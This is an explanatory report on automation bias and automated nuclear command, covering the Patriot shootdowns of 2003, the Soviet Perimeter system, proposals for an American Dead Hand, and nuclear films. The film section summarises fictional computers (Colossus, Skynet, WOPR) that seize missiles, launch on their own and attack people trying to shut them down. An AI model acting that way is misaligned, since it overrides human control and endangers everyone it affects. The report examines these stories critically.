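The experiment's main limitation for nuclear warning is that the cadets could see the right answer on the screen. The researchers left out the harder rounds because a hidden feature made the advice impossible to verify, but an officer judging an ambiguous launch would face much the same problem. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so attentive respondents had plenty of reason to doubt it, whereas operators of a good warning system would rarely have any. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission.

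### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers have made such errors with live weapons, including Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley writes that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistaken shots in a nuclear war, but Patriot had to work in lower and much more crowded airspace. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel.

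Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system's electronic query for friendly aircraft got no answer. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

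The British inquiry found eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending aircraft met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the airmen no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. A US Central Command report described them as newly trained, according to FlightGlobal.

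Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that it could not fire. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. This removed the check that commanders had added, and because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

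The crews had some reason to trust the system. They engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as probable. But the Army knew of weaknesses it had not taught the crews to expect. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but that the information never reached operator training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army conceded that exercises had already shown the system was poor at identifying aircraft. The briefing recommended running the system manually.

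Hawley diagnosed automation bias but traced it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Kahn and colleagues would blame the organisation when its procedures call for too much trust in a machine. A similar disagreement surrounds Lavender, an Israeli program that identified suspected Hamas members. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for it, although it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably incorrect. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

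The explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which is right. Testing individual officers for bias would not have exposed Strategic Air Command's old instruction to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack, because even an officer with perfect judgement would have followed it and started the engines.

### What reduces the errors

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
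| Teaching people about the bias | Skitka: 144 students, alone or in pairs | They followed 2.59 of 6 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training; missed events did not fall |
| Telling people they must verify, or displaying the word "Verify" | Same experiment | No significant effect |
| Adding a second crew member | Same experiment | No significant effect |
| Imposing accountability | Mosier and colleagues: pilots | No significant effect |
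| Showing how reliable each source is | Skitka: 70 students with a written scenario | Most chose the more reliable source |
| Requiring a human judgement first | Both aircraft surveys, without a comparison group | The surveys cannot show whether it helps |
| Practising with machine errors | Patriot training after 2003 | Similar mistakes still occur in tests |

Teaching students about the bias was the only remedy that worked in the flight simulation, and those students still followed more than 40% of the wrong recommendations. Since 2003, Patriot trainees have learned that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also criticised the Army for moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

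The second crew member who failed to help was watching the same display and had multiplication problems to solve, so the result is weak evidence about a second team with its own data and no other duties. The argument for such a team is strong, because separate evidence can reduce false alarms far more than another person looking at the same output. If the adjusted error rates from the aircraft surveys applied to a warning centre, which nobody has shown, an officer who checked each AI warning would stop between 82% and 92% of the false ones, reducing them by a factor of about 5 to 12. In the earlier worked example of dual phenomenology, a second sensor with independent errors reduced false alarms by a factor of 100,000.

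Skitka's engine scenario suggests that the conflicting reading should appear beside the machine's recommendation, so nobody has to look for it. Explanations are riskier because, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Asking officers to record a judgement before they see the machine's answer should at least preserve an independent opinion. Both aircraft surveys asked every participant to do this, and wrong advice still changed some correct answers. This step would also add seconds to every event, and it cannot work if software has already selected which events the officer sees. American warning staff see too many false tracks to judge every one unaided, but they could judge the few that might lead to an emergency conference this way.

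Drills with planted errors would give operators practice at catching mistakes, which they rarely get with a reliable machine. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Airport security services go further and insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A nuclear command could not safely do the same. In November 1979, fighters took off after a simulated attack appeared on live screens. Crews who expected planted attacks might also dismiss a real one as a drill. The errors would therefore have to stay in a separate simulator. The drills would also need to include attacks that the machine misses, because crews who saw only false alarms would learn to distrust every alarm.

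### From the experiments to a real alarm

No experiment reproduces the situation of a leader facing a possible nuclear attack. The students took part for course credit, and the cadets for a small bonus. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado is a closer comparison, since they had a minute to decide and believed a missile was about to hit them. But firing looked like the safe choice to them, whereas a president would know that launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

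It isn't clear which way the difference would push a leader. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people grow more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. Time pressure has the opposite effect, pushing people towards accepting whatever answer is available. A president would also probably hear the assessment from a general instead of reading it on a screen. Automation bias might already have influenced the people who prepared the briefing, in which case the president's own scepticism about computers would be of little use.

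The same kinds of error are likely to carry over to nuclear command, since students, professional pilots and air-defence crews all made them, but the percentages probably won't. Agahi lists excessive reliance on automated systems among the risks of AI in early warning. A command could measure this reliance in warning officers, who handle thousands of events a year, by mixing planted errors with ordinary work in a simulator and recording how often each crew caught them. It would be harder to measure in a president, who may never experience a serious alarm, because anyone playing the part in an exercise would know that no missiles were coming.

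## Retaliating after the leadership is destroyed: Perimeter and the case for automation

Even an accurate warning of attack is of little use if nobody with the authority to respond is alive to receive it. A surprise strike on a capital could kill the leader and likely successors within minutes and cut communications with the forces. Strategists call this decapitation. Hundreds of missiles might survive, but their crews would have no valid order to fire them. An attacker who believed that killing a few dozen people would prevent retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so nuclear states have looked for ways to retaliate without the leader.

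### Passing on the power to retaliate

Retaliation after decapitation requires someone authorized to order it and a way to send the order to the weapons. American presidents preserved the authority by delegating it in advance (predelegation). Blair (1993) writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

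Aircraft and rockets would carry the order. Strategic Air Command kept a command post in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990. From the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force also had the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would record the launch order and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the order to surviving forces for up to half an hour.

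Britain relies on letters of last resort, in which each new prime minister tells the commanders of the country's four missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and joining an ally's forces. A hidden submarine can wait for days, so the commander has time to confirm that the government has been destroyed. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

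| Arrangement | Who decides | How the order travels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predelegation | A commander with advance authority | Any surviving channel | The commander must already hold everything needed for a launch |
| Airborne command post | A surviving leader, or an officer with advance authority | Radio from the aircraft | It must be in the air before its base is hit |
| American relay rockets | Whoever may still give the order | Radio from a rocket in flight | They are useless if nobody with authority survives |
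| Letters of last resort | The prime minister, in advance | The letter is already on board | The commander must judge from the sea whether the government survives |
| Full automation | The leader, in advance | Radio or rockets | Nobody can correct a false trigger |

A British letter is like an automatic system in that a leader may have made the decision long before the attack. But a person still has to conclude that the government is gone, and an attacker cannot know what the letter says.

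### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union was especially exposed to decapitation because its decision-making was centralised. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a government commission recommended in the late 1960s that the country plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. For that to work, an order had to reach the surviving missiles. The designers also wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

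Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was one of the backups they built. The sequence below combines Podvig's account with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a 2001 book that he edited, and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009):

1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the leaders send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connects the circuits that let them. It also allows a reserve command post to order a launch later if certain conditions hold.
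2. **Explosions.** Sensors look for the effects of nuclear explosions on national territory, such as light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure.
3. **Contact.** Equipment checks whether the reserve post can still reach the leaders and the General Staff, the top military command. If it can, the decision stays with the leaders.
4. **The bunker.** If the leaders have given permission, the sensors have recorded explosions and contact is lost, authority passes to duty officers in a hardened bunker.
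5. **Command rockets.** Rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. **Launch.** Missiles in silos that receive the signal can fire without any action by their crews. Relay stations can pass the order to submarines and bombers.

American intelligence saw part of this sequence on 13 November 1984, when it tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, but the launches looked like a routine test. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first missile was a command rocket. It had relayed a launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

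### Whether anyone has to agree

Accounts disagree mainly about the role of the crew in the bunker. Blair wrote that a small team had to be there only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", while the equipment itself formed and sent the launch order. Hoffman, who relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, writes that the duty officers decide whether to launch. Podvig writes that it is unknown how much freedom the officers have, but that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

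Two Soviet insiders disagreed, in interviews with the same American researcher, about whether a fully automatic launch system existed. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that a system was in place that would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader was dead. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the interview notes. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told the researcher, Hines, that it "was never realized". Two senior officials had approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, whom he trusted.

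Surikov is more believable than Korobushin on this point. He was admitting that his own design had failed, while Korobushin was explaining why American plans to strike the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Soviet documents that Podvig cites also support Surikov. Korobushin may have meant only that missiles could leave their silos without a crew, which nobody disputes.

Accounts of the rejected version also differ. Surikov described a trigger that would fire the command rockets once sensors had detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. The 2001 chapter describes a timer that, once activated, would launch the rockets unless someone sent a stop order within a set period. The timer is much more dangerous because the rockets would launch if a broken radio link blocked the stop order, even if the leaders were alive. According to the chapter, the Soviet authorities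 considered that they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun, and never deployed this version.

Neither version needed artificial intelligence. A few sensors, a timer and a fixed rule would have been enough, and Soviet engineers could have built them in the 1980s. The leadership objected to giving up the chance to intervene, and better software would not remove that objection.

### What is known today

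Perimeter probably still exists. Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system "no matter how modern and advanced" it was, but that remark covers much more than Perimeter.

In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump on social media how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer. The exchange shows that Russian politicians find the system useful as a threat, but not how it now works. None of these statements establishes whether officers in the bunker still have to agree to a launch.

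### A machine for waiting

Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that it made a mistaken launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which he and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, say that it was never meant as a doomsday machine. By guaranteeing retaliation, it would keep impatient leaders from firing too early or, as Zheleznyakov put it, "cool down all these hotheads".

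The warning of September 1983 was a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. A leader who fires at once on a warning like that might start a war, but one who waits might die before giving the order. With Perimeter, the leader can send the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm is false, nothing explodes and the leader can stand the forces down. If it is real, others can retaliate even if the leader is killed.

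The argument works only if leaders trust the system to survive an attack, and the Soviet witnesses disagree about whether Soviet leaders did. Podvig believes they largely did. He writes that commanders normally expected to wait for nuclear explosions before launching and felt no pressure to use their missiles or lose them, since a small surviving force would be enough. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

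Surikov told Hines the opposite, that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because people who really knew the equipment did not believe it could ride out an attack. Korobushin denied any intention to strike first but said the main aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so the leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding. The 2001 chapter likewise called launch on warning the main option, a view Podvig no longer holds.

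Documents are better evidence of what the Soviet Union planned than memories are, but they can't show what frightened leaders would have done. Perimeter did not lead Russia to renounce launch on warning. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this provision may be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

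If Perimeter does make leaders more willing to wait, it does so by making later retaliation possible, which officers in a bunker can do. Removing the officers would make leaders slightly more confident that retaliation would follow, but it would also remove the last people who could notice a mistake.

### The case for an automatic response

The argument for going further starts from the concern that an attacker might not believe the threat to retaliate. Once a country has been destroyed, its survivors cannot bring it back by killing millions of people on the other side. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up the freedom to back down can make a threat more believable. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win.

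The extreme version of this is a device that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined in 1960. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes it as a computer that would destroy the Earth if the United States came under attack, and that nobody could stop. Kahn invented it to ridicule the view that nuclear war had to be all-out and automatic.

A threat of automatic retaliation can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret until after the Cold War, so the system could not have deterred the United States. The film *Dr. Strangelove* had made this flaw famous in 1964. Daily Kos (2009) quotes one account that calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake. Podvig found that Soviet officials had discussed switching on the automatic mode in a threatening period and telling the adversary, but the idea had too little support. North Korea, by contrast, has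 announced its threat. It passed a law in 2022 that provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers its command system. However, an announcement can be a bluff, and a state can't easily prove that it has switched such a system on without revealing how to attack it.

Secrecy makes more sense if Yarynich was right about Perimeter's purpose. To calm Soviet leaders, only Soviet leaders needed to know about it.

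In the best-known American proposal, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons are leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They propose that the president approve responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, decide which response fitted it and direct the forces.

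Despite the title, the American system would be very different from Perimeter. Perimeter looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons before any had landed. It would therefore launch on warning, without a president to question a false alarm.

Automation also doesn't solve the problem they describe. They worry about these weapons partly because sensors have trouble detecting them. If a cruise missile flies too low for radar, an AI system will have no more data on it than an officer would. Faster software helps only when sensors detect the attack in time for a computer to respond but too late for a person.

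Lowther and McGiffin are franker about the difficulties than their title suggests. They write that AI has failed in numerous ways and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as one learned the board game Go. They also say that choosing automation matters less to them than getting the government to address the loss of time. They list three other options:

- build forces that can absorb a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways
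- improve intelligence on an enemy's preparations, and strike first if an attack seems imminent
- place missiles close to adversaries, so that they face the same time pressure and agree to arms control

The last two would make a crisis more dangerous. Lowther and McGiffin object to absorbing a strike mainly because it would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership, and because it would require radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. But launching earlier would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save American lives only by destroying weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, or by deterring the attack.

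Submarines already give the United States much of what it needs to absorb a strike. Their crews would still need a launch order, which calls for more ways to pass on authority and messages, but these need not be fast. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

### False triggers

An automatic system must also almost never fire by mistake. Perimeter's requirement of both an explosion and a loss of contact offers limited protection, because a single nuclear explosion in the capital could cause both, whether it came from an enemy missile, an accident or a terrorist bomb. The sensors would not identify who was responsible. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single explosion, presumably because they would have assumed it was accidental. A programmer could require several explosions,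 but an attacker who learned the threshold could try to destroy the leadership with fewer.

When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was off and would be activated only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, immediately added that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, "a pre-wartime period". By that standard, the system might have been on for years. Blair warned that the risk of an accidental launch clearly rises in a crisis, which is also when leaders would activate the system. RAND, an American research institute, lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three paths to inadvertent nuclear war.

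The benefit of automation is also limited by how likely a decapitating strike is without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that submarines and existing backups leave a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that an enemy attempts one. Even if an automatic system deterred every such attempt, it would be worth having only if it started a war by mistake less than once in 100,000 years, which nobody could demonstrate by testing. If submarines became easy to track, the chance of a first strike might rise and a higher error rate would be acceptable, but predelegation and better communications would still be safer responses.

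### Would an automated threat work?

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested Schelling's logic in three preregistered experiments. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin first vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, then explicitly threatens to answer such an attack with at least one nuclear weapon. Either Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, or an AI system launches automatically when it detects NATO's missiles or aircraft.

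The largest effects came from making the threat explicit. In the first experiment, the share of the public who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The effect of automation was less consistent:

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
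|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (0.56 points) |
| Opposition to defying Putin | Higher: 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% | No clear difference | Higher: 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (1.61 points) |

In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents in the automated version that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that line from later experiments because a real system might have an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but was no longer clearly more willing to give in to it.

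The MPs showed the reverse pattern. They thought nuclear use about equally likely, at around 39%, whether or not the threat was automated, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. This fits the theory poorly, because automation is supposed to make people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

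The MPs' result is also statistically fragile. The reported p-value of about 0.04 for the 0.18-point difference comes from a test for an effect in the predicted direction only. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The evidence that automation gives an advantage was inconsistent across the three samples. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that even a real advantage would not justify building such a system. In the first experiment, explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A state that gained from a threat in one crisis might therefore face a better-armed opponent in the next.

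The experiments are only indirectly relevant to Perimeter. In the experiments, Putin's hypothetical system would respond to a conventional attack on an invading army, whereas Perimeter is meant to retaliate after nuclear explosions at home. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on. A real government would probably have to decide without that confirmation and might reasonably suspect that Putin could still turn the system off.

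## Films and novels about computers that control nuclear weapons

*Dr. Strangelove* depicted an automatic Soviet retaliation system in 1964, about twenty years before American intelligence tracked one of Perimeter's command rockets in flight. Writers have returned to the subject many times since. In 2024, the general in charge of American nuclear forces was still responding to the 1983 film *WarGames* when he talked about AI.

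### What the machines do in the stories

In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that became a film in 1964, a technical fault sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow. The title refers to a real safeguard under which bombers on alert turned back unless their crews received a "go" message, so a broken radio could not start a war. This rule did not protect against a false "go" message like the one in the novel. The crews then ignore the president's voice calling them home, because they were taught that an enemy could imitate it.

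In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general, not a computer, starts the war, using a plan that lets a subordinate order an attack if the leadership is dead. A single bomber's attack then triggers the Soviet doomsday machine, which nobody can switch off and which ends the world.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, is about a computer that takes control after the American president gives it command of the missiles. He trusts it with them because it feels no fear or anger. Its designers seal it inside a mountain so that no enemy can disable it, which means they can't disable it either. The computer finds a Soviet counterpart, demands a link to it, and fires missiles when the two governments cut the connection. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet decides that all humans are a threat. In the 1991 sequel, the United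 States had removed human decisions from its strategic defences, and Skynet attacked Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the people trying to shut it down.

*WarGames* (1983) depicts both a false warning of attack and a computer that tries to launch missiles by itself. After missile officers refuse to turn their keys in a drill, officials replace them with a computer called WOPR. A teenager breaks into it, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a simulated Soviet attack that appears on NORAD's live screens, much as a real exercise did in November 1979. When the screens later show a mass attack, the general in charge holds off retaliating and telephones the bases that should have been destroyed, and they answer. WOPR then tries to launch the missiles itself, but stops after playing enough noughts and crosses to learn that some games have no winner.

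In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), humans keep control of the nuclear weapons. A single missile is heading for Chicago, the interceptors fail, and the president has minutes to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. The radars track the missile correctly but can't show who fired it or why.

### The Air Force and the films of 1964

General Curtis LeMay, then the Air Force's chief of staff, called the events in *Fail Safe* "deliberate lies", according to The Dissenter's *‘Fail Safe’ At 60*, which also accuses Pentagon officials of sabotaging the production. The film's closing disclaimer gives the official position that a "rigidly enforced system of safeguards and controls" makes such events impossible (quoted in Murphy, 2025, *Fail Safe (1964)*).

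The Air Force also made a film, *SAC Command Post*, about the president's control over nuclear weapons and the steps crews took to authenticate an order. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, presents it as a response to the novels and films. He infers this partly from timing, since a newspaper in one scene seems to date from June 1963, two months after the New York Times described Kubrick's plot. Burr found no evidence that the Air Force ever showed the film. He suggests that a documentary advertising readiness for nuclear war may have become awkward while President Johnson was trying to avoid crises with Moscow.

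*SAC Command Post* left out predelegation, the practice of giving authority to subordinates in advance, which was among the most closely guarded secrets of the period. It also left out how far bomber crews could act on their own. Kubrick built his plot around predelegation, so on that point his satire was closer to the truth than the official account. LeMay's denial is weak evidence because he could not have discussed predelegation in public.

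### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

*WarGames* has the best-documented claim to have influenced policy. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, draws on interviews and Reagan Library documents. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, in a White House meeting about arms talks, he put down his notes, described the plot to 16 members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answered that "the problem is much worse than you think". Studies and memos followed, and 15 months after asking the question Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of computers and telecommunications.

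The archives provide better evidence for the film screening and the meeting than for the conversation about the film. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), from the Reagan Library, records that the president watched "War Games" on 4 June and met congressional leaders on the morning of 8 June. The library's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) name the 16 members who came and list Vessey among the expected participants. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 8 June (1983) describes the meeting but does not mention the film. Lou Cannon, a journalist who covered Reagan for years, reported the retelling of the plot in a 1991 biography, and Kaplan later added the question to Vessey.

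Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the Camp David screening, remembers Nancy Reagan asking a very similar question. He says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that she broke the silence afterwards by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the boy gets a payphone to work with the ring from a drinks can. Both Reagans may well have asked, but the exact words exchanged with Vessey are less certain than the meeting itself.

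The directive also had a bureaucratic origin. A CIA file, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), contains an early draft and a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, a National Security Council staffer had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 Carter directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, 12 weeks after Reagan saw the film, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The officer who filled in the sheet noted that the new draft greatly widened the policy by also covering computers, and that the NSA's role was controversial.

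The addition of computers and the timing both suggest that Reagan's question mattered. But the draft doesn't mention the film, and officials might have updated the six-year-old policy anyway as computers spread. A House subcommittee also called for revised federal guidance in an April 1984 report, which GAO cited in later testimony. The report came too late to have started the revision, but it may have helped officials finish it. The film most likely brought forward or broadened a revision that some officials already wanted.

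Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer and look through its files. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* asked him whether a teenager could plausibly break into NORAD's computers, he told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's and knew that the NSA had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems for years. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "The WarGames Effect" for experts' use of a film to draw attention to a danger.

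The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the defence secretary and the director of the NSA responsible for protecting sensitive government systems. It also required the government to help private companies protect theirs. Representative Jack Brooks thought this gave a spy agency far too much power inside the country, and Congress passed his bill to override it. The directive had some effect before then, as the government issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* under it in October 1986. That is hard to reconcile with MEL Magazine's account, in which the directive's main committee never formed.

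David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that Reagan's response to the film put more humans in the loop. The released text of NSDD-145 does not support this. It covers interception and unauthorised access, not who may launch a nuclear weapon. The film's other traceable effect was also on computer crime. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says congressional committees watched clips of it while considering the first federal anti-hacking provisions, part of a 1984 crime bill.

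Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's nuclear policy at all, and Reagan's reaction to another film from the same year shows how hard it is to prove otherwise. Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, "left me greatly depressed". But according to Gizmodo, he thought the film confirmed that his tough policy towards the Soviet Union was right.

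### The dispute over *A House of Dynamite*

In Bigelow's film, the defence secretary complains that a system costing $50 billion has only a 50% chance of stopping the missile. On 16 October 2025 the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real system, circulated an internal memo disputing this. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and The Japan Times (2025) carried the report. NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix’s ‘A House of Dynamite’ over defense missile portrayal* reports that the agency attributes the 50% figure to earlier prototypes and says the present ones have not missed in a test for over ten years.

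The two figures cover different tests. *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts 20 attempts to intercept a target in 25 years, about half of them failures. Only three of the attempts took place in the last decade. Three successes in a row are weak evidence that the system always works, because an interceptor that worked half the time would achieve them one time in eight. The agency is right that failures of older designs may understate how well the present ones work. But all the tests took place under simplified conditions, so neither percentage is a good estimate of performance in a real attack.

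Noah Oppenheim stood by his screenplay, and Senator Markey's office said in a letter that the film was consistent with the public record. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found an error in the other direction, since the ground-based interceptors alone have cost more than $60 billion. Slayton, writing for the military news site Task & Purpose, quotes a more favourable passage of the memo, which argues that the film "highlights that deterrence can fail" and so reinforces the need for missile defence.

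The film's larger subject is a president who must choose a response in minutes without knowing who attacked. The argument was about the interceptor hardware, and a better interceptor would make that situation rarer but wouldn't make the choice easier.

### Promising that there is no WOPR

General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, brought up *WarGames* at least twice in 2024. He told reporters in August that the command had no plans for a real WOPR, according to The Washington Times (2024). In November, at an event recorded in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he complained that people had taken an earlier speech to mean that he wanted AI to make nuclear decisions. He said STRATCOM did not have a WOPR and never would. He wanted software to process reconnaissance data, track the state of the forces and help planners. If the president asked for something new, he wanted to offer options in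 a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours.

He had some reason to raise the film himself. The entertainment site We Got This Covered headlined its story on his plans *'Didn't they make a movie about this?'* Other officers have made a looser promise than his. The Air Force and Space Force officials in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* want humans "in or at least on the loop", and a person on the loop can intervene but doesn't have to approve anything. The same officials do, however, rule out letting a machine alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

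People in these debates also refer to Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. O'Brien used the name in the title of his reply to the proposal for an American Dead Hand. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", though he was discussing autonomous weapons in general.

### Misdirection or useful fear

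A promise not to build WOPR is easy to keep, but it leaves most of the risk in place. A president with sole control of the launch order could still be misled by software that misreads reconnaissance data, or by a set of options that arrives in two minutes, before any lawyer has checked it. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake led to an armed team being sent towards a Chinese ship, even though people made every decision. Critics of the films can reasonably argue that people who have learned to look for a computer seizing the missiles will relax once they hear that a human gives the order.

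The films are only partly to blame. *Fail-Safe* is about a false message, *A House of Dynamite* is about missing information, and for most of *WarGames* the danger is that officers will believe their screens. People seem to remember the ending of *WarGames* best. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* describes WOPR, the film's computer, as an AI program that "controls U.S. nuclear weapons", which is accurate but leaves out the false attack on the screens.

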